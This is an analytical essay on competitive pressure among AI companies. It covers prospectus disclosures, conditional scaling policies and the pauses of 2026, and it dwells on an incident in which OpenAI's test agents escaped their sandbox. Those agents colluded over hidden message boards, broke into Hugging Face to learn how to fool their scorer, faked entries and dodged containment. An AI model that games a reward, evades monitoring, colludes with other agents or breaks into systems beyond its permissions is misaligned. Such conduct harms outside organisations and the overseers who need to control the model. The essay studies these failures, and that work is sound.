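In autumn 2026 Anthropic filed a prospectus, the document a company must give investors before it sells shares to the public. In it, Anthropic said that new models bring in customers and revenue, and that it needs a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of releases to stay competitive, according to The Indian Express' *$2 trillion valuation, catastrophic AI risks*. A company that depends on such a schedule has a strong reason to use each new model internally to help build the next one.

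In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the prospectus, Zvi Mowshowitz takes "closing the loop", meaning recursive self-improvement, to be the core of the business plan. He says the company expects to lose to its rivals if it does not achieve this. This is his own summary, and he is critical of how the prospectus treats danger. If he is right, the company is telling investors that it must automate research or fall behind, which matches the arms-race argument's premise that firms are punished for holding back. But a company raising money from the public benefits from presenting an expensive programme as unavoidable, and prospectuses routinely warn that rivals might win.

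Anthropic also warns in the prospectus that AI-assisted research could advance capabilities faster than the company can develop safety measures, as Outlook India's *Anthropic’s IPO Reality Check* reports. In an amended version, Anthropic told investors that it might soon reach the level of sharply accelerated progress defined in its own safety policy, according to UA.News' *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold*. It has not found that any current model crosses that level, and the warning concerns future ones. The company does not expect to be able to let Claude design new leading models safely without meaningful human oversight, and it is considering a policy change that would keep people in control of the work.

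In the amended version, Anthropic also admits that it did not always notice promptly when its own development had sped up. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms can hold each other to a safe pace only if each soon notices when the other exceeds it. If Anthropic itself is late to detect an acceleration, a rival is unlikely to notice in time to react.

According to the prospectus, safety research competes with the development of new models for chips, money and skilled people. The prospectus does not state how much Anthropic spends on safety. In a separate post, the company reported that in a sample week in July 2026, safety received 6% of the computing power for AI research and development, and 12% of the part used for research carried out by AI. One week is limited evidence, and some safety work needs few chips. The 6% is close to the 5% that *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier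 AI* assumes for companies that race, although the 5% is a share of all of a company's computing power.

In Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model, a firm can have a selfish reason to ask for rules while it keeps building, which would explain why a company publishes such warnings and carries on. Someone who doubts the danger can read the same passages as advertising, since the prospect of self-improving AI attracts investors. Companies also have a legal reason to list many risks, because a warning in the prospectus makes it harder for disappointed shareholders to sue. The passages show most reliably that Anthropic intends to keep automating its research and believes, or wants investors to believe, that its position depends on doing so.

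### Does a lead grow?

The feedback equation can also be used to calculate how a gap between two companies changes. Suppose both automate their research, have equal computing power and keep their discoveries secret, and the leader's software is twice as good as its rival's. By the time the rival's software has doubled in quality, the leader's is 2.1 times as good as the rival's if λ/β is 1.2, and 1.9 times as good if λ/β is 0.8. The lead grows when λ/β is above the threshold and shrinks when it is below, but changes slowly when λ/β is close to the threshold.

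The leader stays the same number of months ahead, because the rival follows the same path a fixed time later, but each month of lead gives a larger software advantage when progress is faster. According to Cunningham and colleagues, the computing power needed to reach the level of GPT-2, an OpenAI language model from 2019, fell by a factor of 700 in seven years, or by half about every nine months. At that pace, a company three months ahead has software about 26% more efficient than its rival's. If efficiency doubled every month, the same lead would make its software eight times as efficient.

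How soon that could happen depends on the ratio λ/β. With λ = 0.6 and a ratio of 1.2, software would have to improve about 3.5-billion-fold before its doubling time fell from nine months to one, and it might reach its limits long before that. With the same λ and a ratio of 2, about 1,500-fold would be enough. A small lead could therefore become decisive only if the ratio were well above 1, which the present data allow but do not establish.

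Secrets are also hard to keep, because a latecomer can hire the leader's staff, test its product and copy its research. McCandlish's reason for the cuts in METR's report assumes that rivals could use what Anthropic has learned. The more rivals can copy, the faster they catch up and the less the leader gains from discovering something first.

A lead can also grow because better models bring in revenue, which buys chips for the next models. Cunningham and colleagues think this loop is already operating inside AI companies. Anthropic's revenue rose from about $4.6 billion in all of 2025 to $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026. The company has agreed to pay around $450 billion for cloud computing over the next seven to ten years, according to a Wall Street Journal report that Mowshowitz quotes. But a company that trails in sales can buy chips with investors' money if they believe it can catch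 up. Anthropic itself had raised $141 billion by June 2026.

Recent experience looks more like a series of short leads than one lead that keeps growing. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic's models fell behind those of OpenAI and others in the third quarter of 2026, and that the company then regained first place with Claude Opus 5.5. He expected that lead to last at least until OpenAI's next models appeared. This is one informed observer's ranking, but it fits poorly with the idea that the first company to automate a good part of its research will keep extending its lead. Falling behind also did not ruin Anthropic, whose revenue still grew by 45% that quarter. A company that deliberately slowed down for a year might fare much worse, so this is weak evidence about the effects of restraint.

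Close rivals make it harder for a company to slow down, because customers can switch to a slightly better model and the company may lose first place if it delays a release by a few weeks. They also make it less likely that any company will win decisively. A three-month lead brings one good financial quarter, which is worth far less than the permanent victory in Armstrong's model. If the contest stays like this, it will resemble the perpetual race that Askell and colleagues describe, and each release will bring only a modest reward for cutting corners.

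A company cannot be sure that the contest will stay like this, because nobody knows the ratio λ/β and a company might notice only late that its research had begun to accelerate by itself. It may therefore want to be near the front when that happens, even if it thinks a decisive lead is unlikely now. Anthropic applies the same reasoning to a pause, warning that whoever continues while others stop "could inherit the lead".

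## AI agents that entered other organisations' systems in 2026

AI companies test new models before releasing them, and a company in a race could save time by testing less or guarding its tests less carefully. In July 2026, OpenAI was measuring the hacking skills of AI agents, which are copies of a language model that can run programs and work alone for long periods. The agents escaped from the closed test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. OpenAI found out a week after the attack had ended.

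The agents were working on ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks in which a model must exploit a particular weakness in a piece of software. OpenAI had switched off the safeguards that make its products refuse such work, to find out the most its models could do. About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells with safeguards.

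### Warnings from May onwards

OpenAI's technical report of August 2026 traces the problem to the spring, when agents in training began misusing an internal service that supplied them with software.

| Date | What the agents did | What OpenAI noticed or did |
|---|---|---|
| 12–13 May | Began leaving notes for each other on the service | No response at the time |
| 26 May | Used the service to reach the internet | Around then, one team saw an agent using the notes and others going online without permission |
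| 26–27 June | Took administrator control of the service | A monitoring tool raised an alert, and staff on call advised that the test could continue |
| 4–7 July | Overloaded the service until it failed | Staff found the intrusion, rebuilt the service and resumed the tests |
| 8–13 July | Reached the internet again, set up a new message board and broke into Hugging Face | Did not detect the attack |
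| 19–20 July | Broke into parts of OpenAI's own cloud systems | An alert led staff to the connection with Hugging Face |

The rebuilt service went online early on 6 July, and less than 47 hours later an agent used it to reach an outside website. OpenAI had closed the routes it knew about, but the agents found another. The incident managers did not realise that the agents were working together, so they dealt with a compromised piece of software and did not address the agents' behaviour.

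Hugging Face discovered the intrusion itself. It announced on 16 July that an AI agent had attacked it and that it had told the police, but it did not know whose agent it was, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day as a customer worried about its own data. On 20 July, OpenAI staff found stolen passwords and keys among the agents' files, and Hugging Face recognised two of them as ones it had already replaced. The next day, OpenAI announced that it was responsible. By then it knew that its agents had run their own code on Hugging Face's servers, and it later put the number of servers at 41. The agents had also copied four private collections of code.

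Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) adds that the agents read 956 stored secrets in OpenAI's own systems, including credentials for its security monitoring tool. OpenAI's weak security therefore harmed OpenAI as well as outsiders. The harm to Hugging Face was an externality, because Hugging Face had no say in how OpenAI ran its tests but had to contain an attack and replace its credentials.

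### What the agents were after

For METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI. OpenAI had meant each agent to work alone, but the investigators found that roughly 1,200 of them had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack.

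Within hours of setting up the main message board, the agents had worked out how to produce the answer to any of their tasks. Their instructions said they would fail if they got an answer in the wrong way, and their written reasoning shows that they expected the scoring program to check how they had got it. METR concludes that they broke into Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked, so that they could fool it. OpenAI describes them more simply as looking for solutions online. Neither account suggests that the agents wanted to damage Hugging Face, and one of the company's investigators told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". OpenAI had not set up the check that the agents were trying to get around, so they could have passed by submitting the answers they already had.

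Many of the tasks were unintentionally impossible. Of the 898 tasks, 198 have never been solved by any model, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to be discussed there as a solved one. Agents were also more likely to join the board the longer OpenAI let them work.

Training had made this worse. OpenAI describes an agent that had to recreate a program without seeing it. The agent found a way to reach the original, copied it and received a reward, which made similar behaviour more likely. Over one of the training runs behind the research model, agents increasingly probed systems they should not have touched. OpenAI had also trained this model during the weeks when the first message board and the unauthorised internet access were available. By July, the model had probably learned behaviour that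 staff had failed to stop in May. This creates a small feedback loop, in which a fault in one round of training can shape the next model before anyone has understood the fault.

The agents also recruited each other. Of the 533 that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, over 90% soon joined in. In their reasoning, they recognised that the attack was unethical and outside their task, but they took part anyway to help the others. At least one agent called the activity malicious and stayed out. Some agents gave up their own chance of passing to run risky experiments for the group. The AI shopkeepers that formed cartels had cooperated to raise their own balances, and none of them made a comparable sacrifice.

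METR had agreed not to examine how the behaviour arose in training, whether OpenAI's safeguards were adequate or how well the company had responded. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the report. METR says it disclosed in the report any removal that was important to its conclusions. One critic of the arrangement wants investigators to have the same access and editorial independence as the US agency that investigates transport accidents.

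The investigators had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of words or word fragments long, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack, to read most of the material. METR found the model careless and inclined to take the agents' side, and could not rule out that it had lied.

### Did competition cause the break-in?

OpenAI blames the break-in on an unusual combination of impossible tasks, models that persist for a long time and messages that drew agents away from their goal. It doesn't list deadlines or competition among the causes. But OpenAI wrote about technical lessons and was reviewing its handling of such incidents separately, and METR had agreed not to examine that handling. The two investigations would therefore probably have missed commercial pressure even if there was a lot of it.

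The most direct evidence comes from two OpenAI employees, who warned senior managers by email months before the break-in that the company was not monitoring its newest models properly during tests. The managers replied that testing had to go ahead as fast as possible so that the models could come out on time. The employees say no extra security followed. The New York Times, which saw the messages, published the story in September, and DT Next reprinted it as *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn’t Doing Enough About Security*. The employees are anonymous, and the newspaper is suing OpenAI over copyright. An OpenAI spokesman said the company takes security concerns seriously and has internal channels for reporting them, but he also recognised "a need to move faster" on security.

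This is good evidence of haste, and that managers put the release date ahead of a warning about monitoring, which later failed. It is weaker evidence that haste caused the break-in. OpenAI did not plan to release the research model that did most of the damage, so that model was not holding up a launch, although it ran in the same kind of test environment as models due for release. The employees had worried about monitoring in general, and the published extracts do not show whether they had this service or these tests in mind.

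A company can also be under pressure to meet a release date without having any rivals. A monopolist can promise investors a product by the summer and cut corners to deliver it. OpenAI does have close rivals, and a company can lose first place through a delay of a few weeks, so competition is a likely reason for the hurry, though there is no mention of it in the emails as reported.

Others have also drawn the connection to competition. Joshua Saxe, of the security firm Abundant Security, told the Times that OpenAI's security was what he would expect of a laboratory "focused more on beating its competitors than securing its infrastructure". Marcus (2026) made the same point in the subtitle of *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident*, "They raced ahead, anyway". Both may well be right, but neither adds new evidence about what the managers were thinking. Saxe was judging the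 company's priorities from the state of its security, and Marcus, a long-standing critic of the industry, was commenting on the Times story.

Any role competition played in the decisions of June and July is also guesswork. Staff let a test continue after the alert of 27 June, and when they found the intrusion on 5 July, they repaired the service and resumed testing in only about two days. That looks reckless now, but a team that thought it had fixed a faulty service had an ordinary reason to carry on, even without a competitor.

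OpenAI's remedies give a better idea of how much of a burden caution would have been. It already had software that reads a model's written reasoning and flags suspicious plans, but had used it mainly on agents that write code for its staff. OpenAI estimates that the version now in use would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. Extending an existing tool to cover research tests does not sound ruinously expensive, and in this respect the case resembles Knight Capital, which lacked a second check of its servers. Acting on the alerts is more disruptive. Under the new rules, staff should pause the work if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false. With thousands of agents running at once, that could interrupt research often, and the delays would matter to a company in a hurry.

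### Shorter tests and longer ones

People were worried about hurried safety tests before the break-in. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving staff and outside testers days to check its newest models, compared with months for earlier ones. People familiar with the work blamed competitive pressure. OpenAI replied that it had made its testing more efficient, partly by automating it. That answer is partly reasonable, because a computer can run many standard tests overnight. But automation helps less with dangers that nobody has thought to write a test for, which people find only by spending time with a model.

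This history makes it more believable that a schedule could override a warning in 2026. However, too little testing did not cause the break-in. The test was thorough but poorly secured. OpenAI let some agents work on ExploitGym for far longer than its paying customers can, and the extra time made them more likely to join the message board. If a race contributed, it did so by leaving OpenAI with less attention for security.

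### Similar incidents at rival companies

Google, Meta and Anthropic have disclosed that their most advanced models escaped test environments and attacked other systems without the companies' knowledge. Anthropic's cases go back to April 2026. Anadolu Agency reported in July that three of Anthropic's models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured tests, and that a malicious software package from one of the models had run on 15 systems.

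All four companies compete with each other and had the same kind of accident, which seems to support the arms-race argument, but they also train their models in similar ways. According to OpenAI, all current leading language models sometimes cheat to earn a reward, and testing hacking skills requires switching off some safeguards. A company without rivals could expect similar trouble if it trained and tested its models this way. A misconfigured test is also an ordinary mistake, and is evidence of a race only if someone made it because they were rushed.

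Companies that use the same suppliers can also share a weak point. Dubach notes in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that OpenAI treated incidents involving the UK's AI Security Institute and Irregular, a security firm that tests models for AI companies, as separate from the Hugging Face attack. When one outside tester works for several developers, a single technical fault in its set-up can cause an incident at each of them, which would look like an industry-wide loss of caution.

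Differences between the companies would be better evidence, because they all face much the same competition. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee who leads the AI Futures Project, told the Times that this was "in some sense" a problem specific to OpenAI, which he thought had very bad security and sloppy training. He added that its rivals were not much better. If he is right about OpenAI, competition may have tempted its managers to be careless but did not force them to be, since rivals under similar pressure did at least somewhat better.

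Official inquiries might settle more of this. Alabama's attorney general has subpoenaed OpenAI, and other states have asked the company to preserve documents. Investigators with legal powers can ask for release schedules and the emails around the June alert, which would show whether anyone mentioned a rival when deciding to carry on. The Decoder reports that METR wants AI companies to log all such incidents and have independent researchers investigate the worst ones, or at least review the companies' own investigations.

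### How far people lost control

The agents took unauthorised actions for a purpose nobody had given them, and got past barriers that OpenAI had built to contain them. This is evidence for the premise that such systems are hard to control. Unlike a trading program that repeats a faulty order, the agents changed their methods when people blocked them.

The attack still falls well short of a runaway system. The agents were trying to pass a test and pursued little else. About 7% of the transcripts that METR examined contained faked entries, but these were small experiments, and in the cases METR saw they were aimed at the scoring program rather than at people. OpenAI could stop the agents once it understood what had happened, though this took a great deal of work and meant losing a model. Its staff removed 22 administrator accounts that the agents had created, rebuilt the damaged systems and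 ended all training and use of the research model on 25 July.

In OpenAI's early experiments after the incident, adding the instructions and software that come with its products made a model more than a hundred times less likely to attack infrastructure during the same test. Customers were therefore at much lower risk than the break-in might suggest. The result is less reassuring about research, where a company needs to run models without their usual safeguards and where the newest models spend their first months.

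Perrigo (2026), in *The OpenAI Hack Is Fueling a New Fight Over Open-Source AI*, calls the incident the kind of "warning shot" that people concerned with AI safety had long feared. The way the attack ended supports that reading, because OpenAI's oversight played no part in stopping it. Many of the agents' runs stopped together early on 12 July, for reasons METR could not discover, and Hugging Face cut off the remaining access the next day. If the agents had been pursuing something more harmful than a test score, they would have had another week before OpenAI knew.

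Cleaning up also proved difficult. On 19 July a different research model, from the same family as Astra, which OpenAI had not yet released, found material that the earlier agents had left behind and used it to regain administrator access. Four days later OpenAI believed it had shut down every version of the models involved, but on 29 July it found one more still in use. In September the company's latest model got past new safeguards and reached the internet, and a search of old records found further cases that nobody had noticed. OpenAI then paused training of its most advanced models.

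OpenAI could shut the research model down because it held every copy. Anyone can download open models, and Perrigo reports a widespread view that these are three to six months behind the models that carried out the attack. If an open model with the same skills and tendencies appeared, no single company could shut it down.

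## Safety promises that depend on what rivals do

A company can shut down only its own models, so its caution may achieve little if its competitors carry on. AI companies have written this worry into their safety policies. In September 2023 Anthropic promised to stop building more capable models whenever its safeguards fell behind. In February 2026 it replaced that promise with commitments that depend largely on what its competitors do. OpenAI and Google DeepMind have set similar conditions.

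### Anthropic's promise of 2023

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy ranks models by "AI safety levels", loosely based on the biosafety levels used in laboratories that handle dangerous germs. In the original version, Anthropic (2023) placed its own models at level 2, which meant they showed early signs of dangerous abilities but posed no real risk of catastrophe yet. A level 3 model would substantially raise the risk of catastrophic misuse, for example by helping someone make a biological weapon, or would show early signs of being able to copy itself without human help. Anthropic committed to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever it became able to build a model before it could take the precautions required for that model's level.

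Anthropic planned to test for danger after every fourfold increase in effective computing power, a measure that also counts better training methods, and at least every three months. It aimed to set the tests so that a model would fail them well before it became dangerous. If a model failed and the precautions for the next level were not ready, the company would stop training. It also promised to manage its finances so it could afford a pause.

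The policy addressed competitors in two places. Anthropic could lower a model's level if the dangerous information the model held became widely available, but it would not count information available through rivals' models, to avoid a "race to the bottom". It could also loosen its rules in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state being about to cause a global catastrophe with AI, but not just because a competitor had somewhat lower standards. Anthropic would consult governments before loosening the rules and make its case in public where it could.

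In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, Anthropic called the pause commitment perhaps "the most notable aspect" of its scaling policy. But the board could always change the commitment after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body. According to its change log, Anthropic lengthened the interval between tests to six months when it revised the policy in October 2024, having finished one round three days late. A footnote in that revision also allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if another developer was about to pass a dangerous threshold without equivalent safeguards. The summary of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still described a commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards.

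### What changed in February 2026

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company will do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. For AI that could automate AI research, Anthropic recommends that every developer be able to prevent even the most powerful states from stealing a model and using it to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic itself plans to complete ambitious security research projects. It writes of the industry-wide recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

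Anthropic promises to delay development in two situations, both involving "highly capable" models. Under its working definition, these are models that could compress two years of AI progress at the 2018–2024 pace into one.

If Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will wait until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained. It may stop waiting once it no longer has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, it will wait until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs. It also promises to make an effort to copy a rival's better precaution if the cost is similar, but not necessarily to delay anything for it.

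That leaves out a close race in which at least one competitor is careless, which is the situation at the centre of the arms-race argument. In Armstrong's model with public capabilities, a team with a large enough lead can be completely safe and still win, so Anthropic has promised restraint in the situation where competition does least to prevent it. The condition about careful competitors is also hard to meet, because every one of them must convince Anthropic that it is careful. If each of four rivals had an independent 80% chance of doing so, all four would succeed only 41% of the time.

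In April 2026 Anthropic clarified that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks that appropriate. A later version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* keeps the commitments about competitors and adds that the company "would strongly consider" pausing in other cases. This shows some willingness to stop, but outsiders cannot check whether a company has strongly considered a pause. In October Anthropic announced plans for a policy framework on the pace of AI development by 15 January 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026).

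### Would one company's pause make the world less safe?

Anthropic says it made the change because of a collective action problem. It argued that if one developer paused while others went ahead without strong safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research, and the world could end up less safe as a result. It added that this situation had not yet arisen but looked likely enough to prepare for.

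Whether the conclusion holds depends partly on the kind of danger. Suppose three developers each impose the same small yearly risk of a catastrophic accident, such as losing control of a model during training. If one pauses and the others carry on unchanged, the total risk falls by about a third. The world would become less safe only if the other two each became more than one and a half times as dangerous as before. Misuse is different because a criminal turned away by one company can go to another. A pause by one company might then prevent very little harm, although in 2023 Anthropic had refused to use that excuse.

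Anthropic's argument is therefore strongest if its presence makes its rivals considerably safer. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, believes it does. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls the commercial race to the bottom "very real" but describes a "Race to the Top" that counteracts it. He says that when recruits choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why, and that those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. He also says Anthropic has often given up revenue or much of its commercial lead for its mission. These claims come from the head of a company that competes with those rivals for staff and customers.

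Zvi Mowshowitz accepts that the recruits may have an effect, but suspects that some of them name a practice mainly to show that they would fit in. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, he objects that Anthropic is also racing to build superintelligence, which draws others into that race. He does not think the trade-off is worthwhile, because he considers even the best safety practices available far from adequate. He also notes Amodei's concession that the Race to the Top still works, though less strongly, for a company that is not in the lead. That weakens the case against pausing, since a company that slowed for a few months might keep much of its influence.

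The new policy has a reasonable defence. The board could have abandoned the old promise as soon as it became a burden. Under the new policy, if Anthropic goes ahead because rivals are dangerous too, it must explain itself, publish a comparison with competitors, and have both the board and the trust approve its risk report. Anthropic also thinks outside bodies should ultimately judge all leading developers, which would remove the need for conditions about rivals. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, company frameworks like this one have already been a foundation for AI laws in California, New York and the European Union.

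Critics have a stronger point about the timing. On 10 February 2026 Anthropic reported that its newest model had not reached the company's threshold for automating AI research, but that this was getting harder to rule out with confidence. Two weeks later it published the rewrite, which loosened the promise as it was becoming harder to keep. The dates do not prove a connection, and Anthropic had probably been working on the new text for some time.

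Anthropic clearly expects restraint to be costly. In 2023 it planned its finances around a possible pause, and in 2026 it would not promise to pause alone. Neither decision shows that rivals would have driven it out of business had it kept the original promise. Under the 2023 plan, customers would have kept using existing models during a pause, so revenue would not have stopped at once. When Anthropic delayed the early training of its next model by six weeks in November 2026, Amodei wrote of "costly delays", according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. Such costs are much smaller than the ruin that the strongest form of the arms-race argument requires.

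### OpenAI's promise to step aside

OpenAI made a more generous promise in its 2018 Charter. It was worried that the last stage of work on AGI would become a race without time for safety, so it promised to stop competing with, and start helping, a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI first. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the project would succeed within two years.

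Besides slowing one competitor down, this would turn two racing teams into one, much like the mergers that Armstrong and colleagues recommended. OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* cited the clause, along with a cap on shareholders' returns, as part of a structure meant to give the company the right incentives.

But OpenAI would have to decide that a competitor was both ahead of it and trustworthy, and it has an obvious interest in denying either. It could reject any candidate without openly breaking its word. The clause also gives no guidance if several projects are close at once. The Charter was still on OpenAI's website in June 2026, but Euronews (2026) reported in April that the company's new principles no longer mentioned stepping aside. Sam Altman, its chief executive, had written that the solution was to share the technology broadly so that nobody holds a "ring of power". That is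 hard to reconcile with helping one project finish first. In *Our principles*, OpenAI promises to be transparent about when, how and why its operating principles change.

### Clauses that let standards fall

In April 2025 OpenAI added a clause to its Preparedness Framework, which sets out safeguards for its most dangerous models. If another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI could adjust its requirements. It would first have to confirm that the danger had changed, announce the adjustment, judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards stricter than the rival's. Google DeepMind wrote in its Frontier Safety Framework that some precautions benefit society much less unless all relevant developers take them, so its own adoption of the framework's protocols might depend on whether others adopted similar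 ones.

| Promise | Condition | What the company does |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2023 | Its own safeguards fall behind | Pauses, whatever ordinary competitors do |
| Anthropic, 2026 | It has a clear lead | Delays until the risk is contained or the lead shrinks |
| Anthropic, 2026 | All close competitors are demonstrably careful | Delays until it is at least as careful |
| OpenAI, 2018 | A safety-minded project is close to AGI first | Stops competing and helps |
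| OpenAI, 2025 | A competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards | May loosen its own, but stays stricter than the competitor |
| Google DeepMind, 2025 | Other developers do not adopt similar protocols | May not adopt its own in full |

OpenAI's clause may not last. In August 2026 the company was rewriting the framework, much of which dates from 2023, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* shows that the company was still using the framework on 1 September, when it classed Astra as a critical cybersecurity risk. Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026) puts the computing overhead of OpenAI's new monitoring at about 20%. A competitor without such monitoring could use that computing power for research, which supports the premise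 that oversight takes up significant resources.

In November OpenAI published safeguards for research, internal use and public release, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). The safeguards include training models without an internet connection and the ability to stop a research model's output within 35 seconds. Precautions like these protect outsiders from a company's accidents even if no competitor copies them, so the argument that caution is pointless unless rivals do the same does not apply here.

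### When a conditional promise works

A promise that depends on what a rival does can end a race. In the example of two firms deciding whether to keep oversight, suppose the first firm binds itself to do whatever the second does. Both then earn 10 if the second firm keeps oversight and 7 if it drops it, so the second firm does better by keeping it. The first firm must be unable to break its promise, because it could otherwise earn 14 by dropping oversight while its rival keeps it.

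The firm must also be able to see what the rival is doing. A careless rival earns 14 if the firm fails to notice and 7 if it notices, so the rival does better by being careless unless the firm notices at least 57% of the time. The firm may also mistake a careful rival for a careless one, in which case the rival earns only 4. If the firm makes this mistake a fifth of the time, it must catch real carelessness at least 74% of the time. If it makes the mistake half the time, the rival gains nothing from caution even if the firm catches every case of carelessness.

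The burden of proof matters in these promises. Under Anthropic's condition about careful competitors, a rival that cannot prove its caution counts as careless, so many careful rivals may fail to trigger the promise. OpenAI's 2025 clause keeps the safeguards in place until OpenAI has confirmed that a rival has released something dangerous. This is a better default, and a release is fairly easy to observe. Safeguards during training are much harder to judge from outside, and even OpenAI did not know for a week that its own agents had attacked Hugging Face.

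A promise to relax if others relax can discourage the first breach, as the threat in Fudenberg and Koh's model does. But if one firm relaxes anyway, or the others wrongly think it has, a clause that only lets standards fall gives nobody a reason to raise them again. OpenAI's rule that it must stay stricter than the competitor limits the fall. If all developers had that rule and followed it, none could be the first to lower its standards. A single developer without the rule could still lead the others to relax almost to its own level.

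A promise to hold back once others do has the opposite weakness. If both firms in the example are already racing and each promises to match the other, both can go on racing, earn 7 each and keep their word. To end the race, one of them has to hold back first. That firm earns 4 instead of 7 until the other responds, and 10 instead of 7 afterwards, so one month of restraint together makes up for one month of restraint alone. Going first is a reasonable gamble if the other firm responds quickly, but the losses are large if it takes a year to be convinced.

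Anthropic admits that it will often lack the information to tell whether its conditions hold, and will have to use its best judgement. A company judging its own competitors has a financial reason to doubt their caution. Embedded evaluators, outsiders with access like that of employees, could supply better evidence, and Amodei says Anthropic has begun working with some. They would help with a conditional promise only if Anthropic's competitors also let them in and the companies trusted each other's evaluators.

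## The slowdowns of July to December 2026

In the second half of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each slowed part of their work, although no law required it. If every company that holds back loses ground to rivals, the losses should have begun to appear in these months. The industry calls slowing down on purpose "pacing". Noahpinion's *Should we pace AI self-improvement* describes it as a way to gain time for other precautions, and calls the use of AI to design better AI the biggest question in the debate. An open letter of July 2026 was titled *Pacing the Frontier*, and in September Amodei (2026) used the phrase for his own plan in *We Must Pace the Frontier*.

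### Who stopped what, and for how long

On 18 August, four weeks after admitting that its agents had attacked Hugging Face, OpenAI announced a pause in some of its most advanced training. Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, reported that the company was also moving resources to safety. Dupré (2026), in *OpenAI Halts AI Training on Advanced Model as It Detects Dark Signs*, added that OpenAI would release new models more slowly. The pause applied to reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model practises tasks and earns rewards for success. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, the pause lasted two weeks for models meant for release, and OpenAI delayed its largest planned run until 28 August. Anthropic announced on 31 August that it had halted outside tests of its models' hacking skills and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

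In September the heads of both companies began to talk about slowing down together. Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, reported that at a staff meeting Altman had raised the idea of a voluntary pause with rival developers, though agreement might be difficult. Amodei's essay followed a day after that report. He wanted to slow down for two reasons. AI had been advancing much faster since the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors, and the Hugging Face attack had shown what a swarm of misaligned agents might do. He feared that within 6 to 12 months such a swarm could take over the whole internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

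Amodei thought a pause would have made little sense in 2023, because researchers could have learned little about dangerous models from the weak ones available then. He compared such research to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models misbehave in ways researchers can examine, so he now thinks an extra year or two spent on alignment could greatly reduce the risk.

OpenAI's second pause began on 20 September, after a research model used a configuration error to reach the internet. The company had teams of AI agents try to break out of its restricted environments. According to a statement quoted in The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, the agents found previously unknown software flaws, moved between systems and reached the live internet. OpenAI patched the flaws and restarted reinforcement learning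 and internal use of its leading models on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began.

The public learned of the restart on 23 October (The Straits Times, *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul*, 2026). A rival that had matched the pause and relied on OpenAI's announcements would have kept its own training idle for 22 days after OpenAI restarted, twice the length of the pause. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, such a delay can be enough to end mutual restraint. Outsiders could not confirm the repairs either. Earlier in the year, METR and Redwood Research had found several weaknesses in OpenAI's systems, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had fixed all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but neither organisation had verified this.

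The table also includes releases that the companies held back.

| Start, in 2026 | Company | What it held back | For how long |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | Anthropic | Release of its model Mythos | Until June |
| August | OpenAI | Reinforcement learning for models meant for release | Two weeks |
| August | Anthropic | Riskier training environments | Several weeks |
| 20 September | OpenAI | Reinforcement learning and internal use of its most capable models | 11 days |
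| 28 September | OpenAI | Release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October | Shelved |
| November | Anthropic | Pretraining of its next model | At least six weeks |
| November | Anthropic | General release of some new frontier models | Until it is better at detecting misuse |

OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra after its researchers raised safety concerns, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. Shelving it was costlier than pausing training would have been, because the model was weeks away from earning money.

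### Two proposals on one day

On 30 November Amodei published the second part of his essay. Anthropic had postponed pretraining its next model from November to January to protect the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and to improve its alignment. The company said that no incident had prompted the delay and that it would extend the delay if the improvements were not good enough by January.

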